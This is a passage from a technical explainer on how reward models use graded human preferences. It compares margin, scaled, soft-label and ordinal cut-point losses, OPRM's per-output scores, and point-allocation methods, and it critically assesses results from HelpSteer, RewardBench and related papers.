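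The instructions defined each level concretely. Raters were to answer "much better" if one output was correct and the other wrong, or if only one followed all the instructions. If two outputs were otherwise tied, raters were to prefer the shorter one, so some "slightly better" labels reflect a rule about length more than a preference. These rules should make raters more consistent, but they don't establish how a difference in quality on one prompt compares with a difference on another. For example, a wrong date in a quiz answer and a wrong dose in a medical answer would both make the correct output "much better", with m = 3.

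Even with these rules, raters often disagreed about strength. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The raw answers scored 0.489. The team then cleaned the data in three steps:

1. For each pair, keep the three answers closest to one another, on a scale from −3 to 3 without a zero.
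2. Drop the pair if those three answers still span more than two points. This removed 10% of pairs and raised kappa to 0.843.
3. Average the three answers and round to a whole number, and drop the pair if the result is zero. Another 22% of pairs had an average of zero, and removing them raised kappa to 0.878.

This left 7,118 pairs. Kappa rose largely because the cleaning removed answers that disagreed, so 0.489 better measures how well raters agree about strength.

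A useful side effect of the filters is that whenever a surviving pair has three usable answers, all three favoured the same output. Three answers that span no more than two points but point in different directions can only be a mixture of −1 and 1, which rounds to zero, so those pairs are removed. This makes m a cleaner measure of strength than the combined score that Kaufmann and colleagues calculated from MultiPref, where four slight preferences could produce the same score as a split vote. But the filters also hide disagreement, because a fourth or fifth rater may have chosen the other output.

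### A gain of one point

Wang and colleagues used each loss to train reward models with 70 billion parameters. They started some from an ordinary Llama chat model, which they call training from scratch, and others from a regression model they had already trained to predict the separate helpfulness ratings. The table shows scores on RewardBench.

| Loss | From scratch | From the regression model |
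|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from scratch and by 1.0 when it started from the regression model. The margin loss matched the plain loss in the first case and beat it by 0.3 points in the second. The regression model scored 93.0 before this training, so only the scaled loss improved on it. The regression model also beat all three models trained from scratch, so absolute ratings, which the early projects had largely stopped using for training, worked at least as well here as comparisons. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them.

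Comparisons captured preferences that the ratings missed. When two outputs had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Training the regression model with the scaled loss on preference strengths calculated from differences between the separate ratings lowered its score from 93.0 to 92.9. Training on raters' direct judgements of strength raised it to 93.7.

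Several things make a one-point gain less impressive than it looks:

- RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so a score near 92 has a standard error of about half a point, and somewhat more because small categories count as much as large ones.
- For each setting, the team tested up to four saved versions of the model and reported the one with the highest RewardBench score. This gives every setting some benefit from luck.
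- Removing the prompts that overlapped with RewardBench, of which there were only 42, lowered the best score from 93.7 to 93.3.
- Keeping the pairs with widely spread answers lowered it to 92.7, and also using every rater's answer lowered it to 92.3. Cleaning the labels therefore mattered about as much as the choice of loss.

The results by category give more support to the scaled loss. It raised accuracy in the Chat-Hard category, which compares good answers with great ones, by 3.2 points when training started from scratch and 2.8 when it started from the regression model. Wang and colleagues say this category is the closest to what their raters were judging. On reasoning, the scaled loss did worse than the plain loss from scratch but better from the regression model, and this inconsistency looks more like noise. The margin gave no overall gain from scratch, but it raised accuracy on safety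 by 4.1 points and lowered it on reasoning by 3.1.

The advantage almost disappeared when the team applied the same three losses to DPO. On MT-bench, the language model scored 8.66 with the plain loss, 8.58 with the margin and 8.74 with scaling. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the scores were 52.8, 52.6 and 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly 3 points. Reinforcement learning produced much better language models, but the team didn't compare the three losses with that method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the choice of loss would have affected the final result.

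### Strength from other models

Asking people to grade every preference takes time, and some developers have used models to supply m instead. INF-ORM, a 2024 reward model, used grades from GPT-4o. According to *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), "slightly better" became 1, "better" became 3 and "much better" became 10. Here m multiplies the loss, so a "much better" pair counts ten times as much as a "slightly better" one. This is the scaled loss, although the paper calls it a margin.

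*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* measured preference strength with an ensemble of ten reward models. The team trained all ten on the same binary labels, from the Anthropic dataset of helpful and harmless replies, but in a different random order for each model. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected output's reward from the chosen output's and averaged the difference across the ten models.

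The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, so models trained on those labels still tended to favour the other output. To check the measure, the team asked GPT-4 to judge a separate set of pairs. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest averages, but on only 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

This shows that the ensemble can find doubtful labels, which is different from measuring how much better one output is than another. The ten models learned only from binary labels, so their average gap adds no new information from raters. It mainly reflects how well a label fits the rest of the data. An obvious but trivial improvement, such as correcting a typo, could produce a large average gap because the labels on similar pairs all agree.

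The team then used the average as a margin. (The paper's formula subtracts it outside the logarithm, where a fixed number would not affect training, but the text refers to the Llama 2 method, which subtracts it inside.) A negative margin reduces the effect of a doubtful label. For example, one pair about how to study for a test had an average of −5.86. At a reward gap of zero, this margin reduces the size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap from 0.5 to 0.003.

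The margin improved accuracy on most of the data but didn't solve the problem of wrong labels. With the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then fell. The team got steadier results when they also reversed or softened the doubtful labels. They then trained language models by reinforcement learning without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. The language models moved away rapidly and erratically late in training with the plain and margin reward models, but at a steady rate with the reward models trained on reversed or softened labels.

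The results on the strongest 10% of pairs are evidence against margins in particular. When the reward model was trained on these pairs alone, the loss fell almost to zero very quickly, and the team thinks the model was learning superficial patterns. Adding a margin helped only a little, because the gaps were already wide, while soft labels helped more. Soft labels limit the gap on a strong preference, which was an advantage here even though it had seemed like a defect.

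Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used GPT-4 to grade pairs from the same Anthropic dataset on a four-level scale. Adding these grades as margins raised accuracy from 60.8% to 61.7% on the dataset's own test labels and from 64.3% to 65.6% on pairs labelled by GPT-4. The gain was larger on the GPT-4-labelled pairs, where GPT-4 had supplied both the margins and the test labels.

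They also devised a margin that needs no grades. It equals the average reward gap in the current batch of training pairs and applies only to pairs whose gap is below that average. They report that this improved accuracy too. If so, some of the benefit of graded margins may come simply from training the model more strongly to widen narrow gaps. But Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, found that the plain loss consistently beat several alternatives designed to widen gaps, none of which used raters' grades. Shuffling the margins among the pairs, as Kaufmann and colleagues did with their agreement scores, would be a useful control, but neither Touvron and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues report such a test.

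### Newer reward models

Nvidia has kept the scaled loss. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used it in *HelpSteer3-Preference* to train reward models on a larger set of human preferences, citing the 2024 result. These models scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, a harder test than RewardBench, and beat earlier models by about ten points. The dataset was more than four times as large and covered more subjects and languages, so the improvement is only weak evidence about the effect of the loss.

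The same paper calls RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and some questions contained clues to the preferred answer. In the maths problems, for example, the preferred answers put the result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "Answer". The main evidence for the scaled loss therefore comes from a benchmark its developers have since abandoned.

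HelpSteer3-Preference also shows that m can depend on who does the rating. Raters from one supplier, who judged general, science and coding prompts, most often rated one of the two responses "better". Raters from another supplier, who judged multilingual prompts, gave more answers near the middle of the scale. HelpSteer3-Preference suggests that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced smaller differences. If training is the reason, the scaled loss gives the first supplier's pairs unjustified extra weight.

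Outside Nvidia, the plain Bradley–Terry loss remains the usual choice. *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) used it to train a reward model for images and text, after excluding pairs of responses that were equal or nearly equal in quality. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still calls it the most common objective for reward models. Many developers thus use graded answers to decide which pairs to keep, then train as if the remaining preferences were equally strong.

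Developers who use margins or weights choose the numbers by hand. A "much better" rating counts three times as much as a "slightly better" one in Nvidia's loss and ten times as much in INF-ORM's. Afsharrad and colleagues, who tested both kinds of loss on HelpSteer data, object that neither is based on a model of how raters choose a level. For margins, a short calculation supports this objection. If σ(Δ − m) were the probability of each rating, the eight possible ratings of an evenly matched pair would have a total probability of 1.87 under Llama 2's large margins, instead of 1.

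## Graded answers as ordered categories with learned cut-points

Ordinal regression models the probability that a rater will choose each level, which margins and weights do not. It places the reward gap between outputs A and B on a line, and boundaries called cut-points divide the line into levels, from "B much better" on the left to "A much better" on the right. The model assumes that the rater's impression of a pair equals the reward gap plus a random error, and that the rater reports the level in which that impression falls. Training fits the rewards and cut-points together, so the developer doesn't have to decide how far apart "slightly better" and "much better" are.

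If a level lies between cut-points a and b, its probability is

P(level) = σ(b − Δ) − σ(a − Δ),

and the loss is the negative log of the probability of the level the rater chose. The leftmost level has a = −∞ and the rightmost has b = ∞, so the probabilities of all levels add up to 1. Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, described this model for comparisons on a seven-level scale, and Afsharrad and colleagues applied it to reward models.

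### A five-level example

Suppose the cut-points are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. The table shows the probability of each answer at three reward gaps.

| Reward gap Δ | B much better | B slightly better | Equal | A slightly better | A much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.73 |

At a gap of 1, the loss is 1.04 if the rater answers "A slightly better" and 3.05 if the answer is "B much better". The negative gradient of the loss with respect to the gap Δ is σ(b − Δ) − σ(Δ − a), which is zero halfway between the two cut-points. Training on the label "A slightly better" therefore moves the gap towards 1.25, and training on "equal" moves it towards 0.

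The top level has no upper cut-point, so its push is 1 − σ(Δ − 2), the same as in the margin loss with a margin of 2, except that here the margin is learned. Ordinal regression thus gives weak preferences a finite target, as soft labels do, but not the strongest ones. At a gap of 3, the label "A slightly better" narrows the gap with a push of 0.66, while "A much better" widens it with a push of 0.27.

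With two levels and a single cut-point at zero, the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With three levels and cut-points at −log λ and log λ, it becomes the Rao–Kupper model of ties.

### What the cut-points measure

Agresti fitted the model to an experiment from the 1950s in which 30 secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon. The positive cut-points were 0.37, 0.83 and 2.40, which made the "moderate" category more than three times as wide as the "mild" one. Equally spaced margins would therefore have described these raters badly. The model did well, predicting that 11.6 of the 30 secretaries would report a strong preference for the best ribbon over the worst, compared with the 12 who did.

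A second model, in which each step up the scale multiplies the odds that a rating favours the better ribbon by the same factor, fitted the same data about equally well. For the same two ribbons, the odds were 3.4 to 1 among mild preferences, 11.5 to 1 among moderate ones and 38.9 to 1 among strong ones. The chance that a rating of strength m favours A is then σ(mΔ), in suitable units. Geometric DPO also multiplies the gap by strength inside the logistic function, so its loss would make sense if raters behaved as this older model describes.

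Cut-points describe how people use a scale, which varies from person to person. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, notes that some people use only part of a scale, and reviews models with separate cut-points for each person or group. Such models could help with HelpSteer3, where raters from the two suppliers used the scale differently, but Afsharrad and colleagues learned one set of cut-points for all raters.

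Learned cut-points don't solve the exchange-rate problem either, because a label in the top level doesn't show how far beyond the last cut-point the pair lies.

### Why the cut-points need a penalty

Suppose a pair labelled "A slightly better" has a score gap of 1.25, halfway between the cut-points 0.5 and 2. The model gives that label a probability of 0.36. Doubling every score and cut-point raises the probability to 0.64, and multiplying them by ten raises it to 0.999, although every pair stays in the same level. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if all training pairs lie in their correct levels, such scaling can always reduce the loss further, so no finite solution is best. Pairs in the wrong level limit the scaling because their loss grows with it, but a large network can fit most of its training data, which leaves few such pairs.

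They remedy this by adding λ times the sum of the squared cut-points to the loss (this λ is unrelated to the one for ties). In a run on HelpSteer3 without the penalty, the cut-points grew throughout training. The cut-points settled early with λ = 1, but with λ = 0.1 they jumped suddenly between stable periods, and the team excluded model versions saved during a jump.

The penalty reintroduces manual tuning, which Afsharrad and colleagues criticise in methods that use margins and weights. In their experiments, the useful values of its coefficient λ ranged from 0.1 to 5 and varied by base model and dataset. Contrary to their suggestion, the penalty also doesn't guarantee finite scores, because a "much better" label keeps pushing the two responses' scores apart even when the cut-points are fixed. The scores did stay bounded in their runs.

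### When the cut-points should be symmetric

If presentation order has no effect, "A much better" means the same as "B much better" when the two outputs are swapped. Agresti and Afsharrad et al. both show that the cut-points must then mirror each other around zero. On a seven-level scale, this symmetry reduces the number of cut-points to learn from six to three.

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested free cut-points, which need not be symmetric, reasoning that raters may be more cautious about strong praise than about strong criticism. This difference in caution doesn't justify asymmetry here, because calling A much better than B both praises A and criticises B, and the two ends of the scale differ only in the order in which the outputs are presented.

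Order may have had a small effect in HelpSteer2, where the second output won 41.6% of comparisons and the first won 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second outputs, or that raters favoured what they had read last. The first explanation would leave the cut-points symmetric, because the reward gap already reflects the difference in quality. The second can be modelled by adding one constant to the reward gap. *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes this standard method, which statisticians also use to model home advantage in sport.

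### Results against margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad and colleagues compared three ordinal methods with the three older losses. Two of the ordinal methods use the loss described above, one with symmetric cut-points and the other with free ones. The third, the all-threshold loss, adds a separate logistic penalty for each cut-point. In the five-level example, the penalties for "A slightly better" push the gap above −2, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 2. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench, with the mean of the six settings in the last row.

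| Data and base model | Margin | Scaled | Soft labels | Ordinal, symmetric | Ordinal, free | All-threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | **84.3%** | 80.9% | 82.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | **80.0%** | 69.4% | 77.9% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | **80.7%** | 76.8% | 77.7% | 79.2% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | **80.7%** | 76.5% | 76.4% |
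| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | **75.6%** | 69.9% | 74.9% | 70.4% | 68.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | **76.4%** | 68.5% | 67.4% |
| Mean | 75.4% | 76.8% | 73.8% | 78.5% | 75.1% | 75.3% |

The symmetric version came first in three settings, one of them by only 0.2 points, and had the best mean. On the harder RM-Bench, it came first in four of six settings, and its mean was 1.0 point above that of the margin loss, 1.8 above that of the scaled loss and 3.9 above that of soft labels. A developer who has to pick one method without testing has some reason to pick this one.

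It is less clear why the symmetric version leads. The version with free cut-points uses the same model of raters and can represent symmetric cut-points exactly, yet its mean on RewardBench was slightly below that of the margin loss. Afsharrad and colleagues take the gap between the two versions as support for symmetry in human preferences. But with Zephyr on HelpSteer3 the gap was 7.9 points, which is large for a change that adds only three parameters to a network of 7 billion. Each result comes from a single random seed, so much of the variation in the table may be due to chance.

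The table has no plain Bradley–Terry results, so it can't show how much any of the six methods gains from graded labels. Tuning may also have favoured the ordinal methods, because the team adjusted λ to the base model and dataset but doesn't describe any search over the other methods' margins, weights or soft labels.

### Predicting the level

Since the model gives every level a probability, it can also predict how strongly raters will prefer an output. For the symmetric method with Llama, Afsharrad and colleagues report about 55% exact accuracy and 85% within one level on HelpSteer3 validation data, but 29.7% and 72.5% on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs. HelpSteer3 is larger and has a different mix of labels. In Wang and colleagues' HelpSteer3 data, the labels for most groups of prompts peak at "better" in each direction, while the most common level in HelpSteer2 is zero.

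For comparison, the team froze reward models trained with the older losses and fitted cut-points to their reward gaps. The last row below is an estimate, based on the label shares in all of HelpSteer2, for a method that always answers "equal".

| Method, on 448 held-out pairs | Exact level | Within one level | Average error in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled, cut-points added later | 10.9% | 37.1% | 2.67 |
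| Margin, cut-points added later | 16.1% | 48.7% | 2.18 |
| Soft labels, cut-points added later | 12.9% | 47.8% | 1.73 |
| Ordinal, symmetric | 29.7% | 72.5% | 1.06 |
| Always "equal" | about 22% | about 55% | about 1.4 |

Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that scores and cut-points have to be learned together. But all three rival methods did worse than always giving the same answer, which suggests that the cut-points were poorly fitted. The team fitted them on the same pairs used to train the reward models, and reward gaps can be much wider on those pairs than on new ones. The margin model came within two levels on 95.7% of training pairs but only 59.6% of held-out ones. Fitting the cut-points on separate data would have been a fairer test.

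The ordinal model beat always predicting the same level by about 8 points on exact levels and 17 points within one level, so it learned something about preference strength. But the zero level fits the theory poorly, because a zero in HelpSteer2 comes from averaging the scores of raters who disagreed, while the model treats it as one person's judgement that the outputs are equally good.

### The size of the errors

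Afsharrad and colleagues also counted how often the Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 scored the worse output higher on RewardBench, and by how much. The plain Bradley–Terry model, which appears only in this test, made 433 such errors, with an average margin of 3.83. The ordinal model made 282, with an average margin of 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues describe this 87% smaller margin as evidence that the ordinal model errs only on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence.

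The appendix defines the size of an error as the raw difference between two scores, without adjusting for each model's scale. The penalty keeps the ordinal model's score gaps small, while the Bradley–Terry model has no comparable constraint. Dividing all of the Bradley–Terry model's scores by 7.6 would reduce its average error to 0.50 without changing any ranking. Its largest errors would fall from about 20 to 2.6, close to the ordinal model's maximum of about 2.5. A difference in scale alone could therefore explain the ordinal model's smaller errors. Dividing each model's average error by its average gap on correctly ranked pairs would show whether it does, but the paper doesn't report those gaps.

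The drop in errors doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. On RewardBench's 2,985 comparisons, 282 errors is an accuracy of 90.6%, but the main table lists 84.3% for the same method. The 84.3% is an average over four categories of different sizes, which explains only part of the difference.

### Training on altered labels

To test the symmetric method's resistance to noise, the team altered some HelpSteer2 labels before training Llama. One kind of noise moved a label up or down one level, with equal probability. The other replaced it with one of the seven levels at random. The table shows RewardBench averages.

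| Share of labels altered | Moved by one level | Replaced at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Moving every label by one level in a random direction did no measurable harm. Afsharrad and colleagues call these moves systematic noise and say that the cut-points absorb the bias. But because the directions were random, there was hardly any bias to absorb. A rater who always exaggerates would be a better test of that claim.

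A one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it never turns a preference for A into a preference for B. RewardBench checks only which output scores higher, so it is insensitive to this kind of change. Blurring all the levels left the average score unchanged, which casts some doubt on how much exact levels contributed to the method's scores.

Random replacement hurt more, but not every replaced label reverses a preference. Three of the seven levels favour the wrong output, so replacing a quarter of the labels reverses about 11% of the clear preferences. The team didn't run the older losses on the altered labels, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinal regression tolerates noise better than those losses do. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions rose from 80.4% to 88.1% when every label was wrong by up to one level, which gives some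 idea of the variation between runs.

### Grading each output instead of the pair

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* instead applies ordered levels to each output's quality. Its ordinal probabilistic reward model (OPRM) prompts a language model to rate an output from 1 to 9 and uses the next-word probability of each digit as the probability of that score. The probability that A beats B is the chance that a score drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. If A gets 7 with probability 0.6 and 5 otherwise, and B gets 6 or 4 with equal probability, A wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

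With cut-points, a level describes the difference between two outputs, so "slightly better" could apply to two excellent outputs or two terrible ones. OPRM's levels describe the outputs themselves, so a developer could set a minimum acceptable score. Its basic version also needs only binary labels. Training on these pushes every winner's score towards 9 and every loser's towards 1, much as it widens the gap in a Bradley–Terry model, but OPRM's fixed scale limits how wide the gap can become.

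Unlike a single score, a distribution with two peaks could show that an output divides people, as the political joke does. But OPRM computes its reward by averaging the distribution into one number, which loses this information.

OPRM was trained on about 130,000 preference pairs. Replacing its loss with the Bradley–Terry loss on the same 32-billion-parameter base model lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. Both versions used the same binary labels, so OPRM's advantage came from the form of the model.

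An optional second method uses graded labels. It labels each output as good, normal or bad and steers its score towards 7–9, 4–6 or 1–3 respectively. On general data, where GPT-4o supplied most of the labels, this lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's average over four benchmarks from 74.2 to 73.9. Labels from human experts on role-play dialogues worked better. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on role-play and general data together.

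| Method | Correctly ordered pairs | Top-scored output marked good |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 73.8% | 51.2% |
| Bradley–Terry, weighted by the marks | 75.3% | 53.4% |
| OPRM | 74.4% | 54.1% |
| OPRM with the marks | 75.8% | 55.8% |

The experts' marks improved pair accuracy by 1.5 points with Bradley–Terry and 1.4 with OPRM. Adding the marks to Bradley–Terry improved pair accuracy more than switching to OPRM without them.

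## Dividing points or money among several outputs

In split allocation, a rater looks at several outputs together and divides a fixed total, usually 100 points, among them. OPRM instead grades outputs one at a time, and cut-point models compare them in pairs. Suppose a rater gives 60 points to output A, 30 to B and 10 to C. A ranking would record only the order A, B, C, which would be the same for a split of 35, 33 and 32. The split also shows that A is well ahead, but what a point means depends on how the rater understood the task.

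### Probabilities or amounts of value

The rater may mean that A has a 60% chance of being the best of the three. The reward model then turns its scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is the Plackett–Luce formula for the first choice in a ranking. With s(A), s(B) and s(C) as those probabilities, the loss is their cross-entropy with the rater's shares:

loss = −0.6 log s(A) − 0.3 log s(B) − 0.1 log s(C).

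Each training step changes an output's reward in proportion to its share minus its predicted probability. If all three rewards start out equal, every prediction is 0.33. The difference is then 0.27 for A, −0.23 for C and close to zero for B, so the first step raises A's reward, lowers C's and hardly changes B's. Training stops when the predictions match the shares. A is then twice as probable as B, so its reward is higher by log 2. With two outputs, the loss is the same as the soft-label loss.

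The rater may instead mean that A is better than B by 30 points of value. That calls for regression, which fits the reward gaps to the differences in points:

loss = Σ over pairs of (r(i) − r(j) − c(qᵢ − qⱼ))²,

where qᵢ is the number of points for output i and the constant c converts points into reward.

| Pair | Gap if shares are probabilities | Difference if shares are value | Gap with c = 0.1 |
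|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | log 2 = 0.69 | 30 points | 3 |
| B over C | log 3 = 1.10 | 20 points | 2 |
| A over C | log 6 = 1.79 | 50 points | 5 |

The step from B to C is larger than the step from A to B if the shares are probabilities, but smaller if they are amounts of value. The two interpretations therefore differ in more than scale, and no choice of c can reconcile them.

A rater dividing 100 points between a text with a typo and its corrected version might give the corrected text 99 if the points represent the probability that it is better, but only 51 if they represent its share of the value. If the instructions don't say which is meant, a dataset could contain both answers for the same pair.

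Collewet and Koster (2023), in *Preference estimation from point allocation experiments*, review how social scientists have interpreted such splits and find a third possibility, in which the ratio of the points matters, so A is worth twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C. The equation for fitting ratios is the same as the one for probabilities, except that the score it recovers is the logarithm of an output's value, so a good fit can't show which of these two interpretations is right. Ratios also require a natural zero, which is hard to define for a language model's outputs. A dangerous answer may be worth less than no answer, but nobody can give it a negative share.

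People may also spread their points because they like variety. Collewet and Koster model this by adding a bonus for even splits, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ, to the total value Σ qᵢVᵢ, where qᵢ is the share given to output i, Vᵢ is its value, and the shares add up to 1. The split that maximises the sum is again a softmax of the values. Reinforcement learning with the usual penalty has the same solution when the outputs start out equally likely and the penalty has a weight of 1. A rater who gives 60, 30 and 10 points to three jokes could be sure which is funniest and be describing how often the language model should tell each one.

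### Zero shares

Under the first interpretation, a split of 60, 40 and 0 points implies an infinite reward gap between the third output and the other two, so training keeps pushing the third score down, as it does with the loser of a binary label. Replacing the zero with a small number makes the gap finite, but its size then depends on the number the developer chooses. Using one point puts A's reward about 4.1 above the third output's, while using a tenth of a point puts it 6.4 above.

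According to Collewet and Koster, economists can avoid this choice by using median regression, which fits the median of many answers, so the size of the number standing in for infinity makes no difference. This works when most answers to similar questions are above zero. A reward model with one split per prompt and many zeros would benefit less.

Zeros are easy to fit when points are treated as amounts of value, but they hide information. An output slightly too weak to deserve a point gets the same zero as one that could injure somebody. The fixed total also limits how large a difference the rater can express. If n outputs are evenly spaced in quality and the worst gets nothing, the best can get at most 200/n points. That is 100 points for two outputs, 67 for three and 22 for nine, the largest number that InstructGPT's raters ranked. A 20-point lead among nine outputs may therefore mean much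 more than a 20-point lead between two.

### Good sets and bad sets

Raters divide 100 points whether the three outputs are all excellent or all terrible, so a split, like a binary label, can't show which set is better. A developer could fix this by adding "no answer" as a fourth option that can also receive points. For a bad set, the rater might give the outputs 5, 3 and 1 points and "no answer" the other 91.

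Dividing a fixed total for each prompt also does not show how much a difference on one prompt matters relative to a difference on another. The Whitfill–Slocum theorem shows that binary labels lack this information too. If a rater splits 100 points into 60, 30 and 10 on both a medical question and a question of style, the reported differences are identical, even if far more depends on the medical answer. To compare prompts, the rater would have to divide one total among improvements to several of them.

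### Near-copies

Sampling a language model repeatedly often produces two outputs that are almost the same. Suppose the rater from the first example also sees A′, a near-copy of A. The chance that either A or A′ is best is still 60%, so each gets 30 points, the same as B. Training on this split would remove A's lead over B, although neither output has changed.

| Split | A | A′ | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
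| Without the copy | 60 | – | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of being best, with the copy | 30 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| What the old scores predict under softmax | 37.5 | 37.5 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| What would preserve the differences | 45 | 45 | 15 | −5 |

The softmax row keeps A twice as probable as B because the formula assumes that an extra output takes points from all the others in proportion to their shares. But a near-copy takes points mostly from the output it resembles. Treating the points as measures of value does not solve the problem either. Keeping the original differences would require a negative share for C, so the rater has to shrink the differences to fit them into 100 points.

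Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives the example of a group choosing between a Chinese and an Indian restaurant, with a second, very similar Chinese restaurant then added to the list. According to the paper, near-identical responses are likely to be common with chatbots. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes a strict standard for training methods, under which adding a clone must not change the learned reward function. A split of points or money fails this standard if each share is read as the chance that the output is best.

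Near-duplicate outputs, or clones, can also distort the results of binary comparisons. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* notes that some standard methods implicitly rank outputs by Borda count, a voting rule that clones can badly distort. There, a clone changes which comparisons are in the dataset, but the label on A against B stays the same. When a rater divides points or money among outputs, a clone changes the label itself, so a developer would need to remove near-duplicates before showing the outputs to the rater.

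### From psychology to marketing

Psychologists were using this method, known as constant-sum scaling or point allocation, by the late 1940s to measure how intense people found various stimuli. Market researchers later asked shoppers to divide chips among brands, and health economists asked members of the public to divide donor livers or a treatment budget among groups of patients. In decision analysis, people usually divide points among criteria, such as the price and safety of a car, to show how much each should count.

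The commercial evidence is encouraging but indirect. ASSESSOR, a system for forecasting sales of new packaged goods, grew out of this work in marketing. According to *The ASSESSOR Pre-Test Market Evaluation System*, a consulting firm applied it to 450 products over about a decade, and one study indicated that it cut the failure rate in test markets by almost half. However, ASSESSOR combines several models and measurements, so the improvement can't be attributed to the points alone.

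Researchers in these fields also studied what people mean by their points. Hauser and Shugan (1980), in *Intensity Measures of Consumer Preference*, devised statistical tests of whether a consumer's answers follow differences, ratios or probabilities. A developer could run a simple version with three pairs. If a rater splits the points 70 to 30 for A against B and again for B against C, the predicted split for A against C is 90 to 10 if differences add, or about 84 to 16 if ratios multiply. In a study of new telecommunications devices, Hauser and Shugan found that most consumers could give meaningful judgements of intensity, and that models based on these judgements outperformed models based on order alone on several criteria.

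An experiment by Hagerty and Birnbaum (1978) suggests that people compare two stimuli by their difference even when asked for a ratio. Judges compared stimuli in six ways, some of which asked for ratios and some for differences. A theory in which people always subtract explained all six sets of answers with a single set of values for the stimuli, while a theory that treated the ratio answers as true ratios did not. A rater who gives A twice as many points as B may therefore not think A is twice as good, even if the instructions ask for points in proportion to quality.

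Decision analysts sometimes treat the points as votes. Mohammadi (2022), in *Unified Bayesian Frameworks for Multi-criteria Decision-making Problems*, models a division of 100 points as 100 independent draws from the person's underlying weights. This gives the same best-fitting shares as the cross-entropy loss, but makes the loss 100 times as large. One rater's split would then count as much as 100 people's separate choices, which is far more than a single opinion deserves. If a developer mixed such splits with ordinary binary labels, the splits would dominate training.

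### How reliable divided points are

The main alternative to point allocation is direct rating, in which people score each item on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10. Researchers can rescale the ratings to add up to 100, but the two methods still produce different numbers.

Doyle (1999), in *Elicitation and Context Effects in Judgments*, found that direct ratings fall in nearly equal steps from the first-ranked item to the last, while divided points fall steeply at first and then level off. The same curve appeared in tasks that naturally have a fixed total, such as allocating a budget. The split of 60, 30 and 10 has this shape, dropping 30 points and then 20. A developer who treats the points as a measure of value would conclude that A and B differ more than B and C, but the format may have caused that difference.

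Divided points also vary more than direct ratings from one occasion to the next. In *Testing the reliability of weight elicitation methods*, Bottomley, Doyle and Green (2000) had people weigh attributes twice and applied both sets of weights to simulated options. The two sets led to the same choice 88% of the time with direct rating and 74% of the time with point allocation. Participants also preferred direct rating.

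Those tests measured consistency, but a consistent answer can still be wrong. Bottomley and Doyle (2013), in *Comparing the validity of numerical judgments*, therefore used a task with known answers: judging the lengths of bars in charts. For individuals, direct rating was more accurate than dividing points and produced closer agreement between people. The two methods were equally accurate when many people's judgements were combined. Correcting for each method's known bias improved the ratings but not the divided points.

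Most preference datasets have one rater per item, so the result for individuals seems more relevant, although a reward model partly averages over raters when it learns from similar prompts. None of these experiments involved reading long texts, but they give developers little reason to impose a fixed total. Ratings can also record that every output is bad, which a split can't do without an extra option.

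One variant, Max100, avoids some of the problems of dividing a fixed total. Bottomley and Doyle (2001) tested it in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*. People give the most important item 100 and rate the others relative to it. Applied to outputs, Max100 would let a near-copy of the best one also receive 100 without taking points from the rest.

Netzer and Srinivasan designed the second variant for market research on products with ten or more attributes. People first rank the attributes and then divide points between two at a time. A rater could do the same with outputs. In the original example, splits of 67 to 33 between A and B and 75 to 25 between B and C would imply the same gaps of log 2 and log 3. Each answer is an ordinary soft label on a pair, and a near-copy of A no longer affects the comparison between A and B. Collewet and Koster mention an early argument that people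 find it easier to consider two options at a time, though later comparisons found no systematic difference in the answers.

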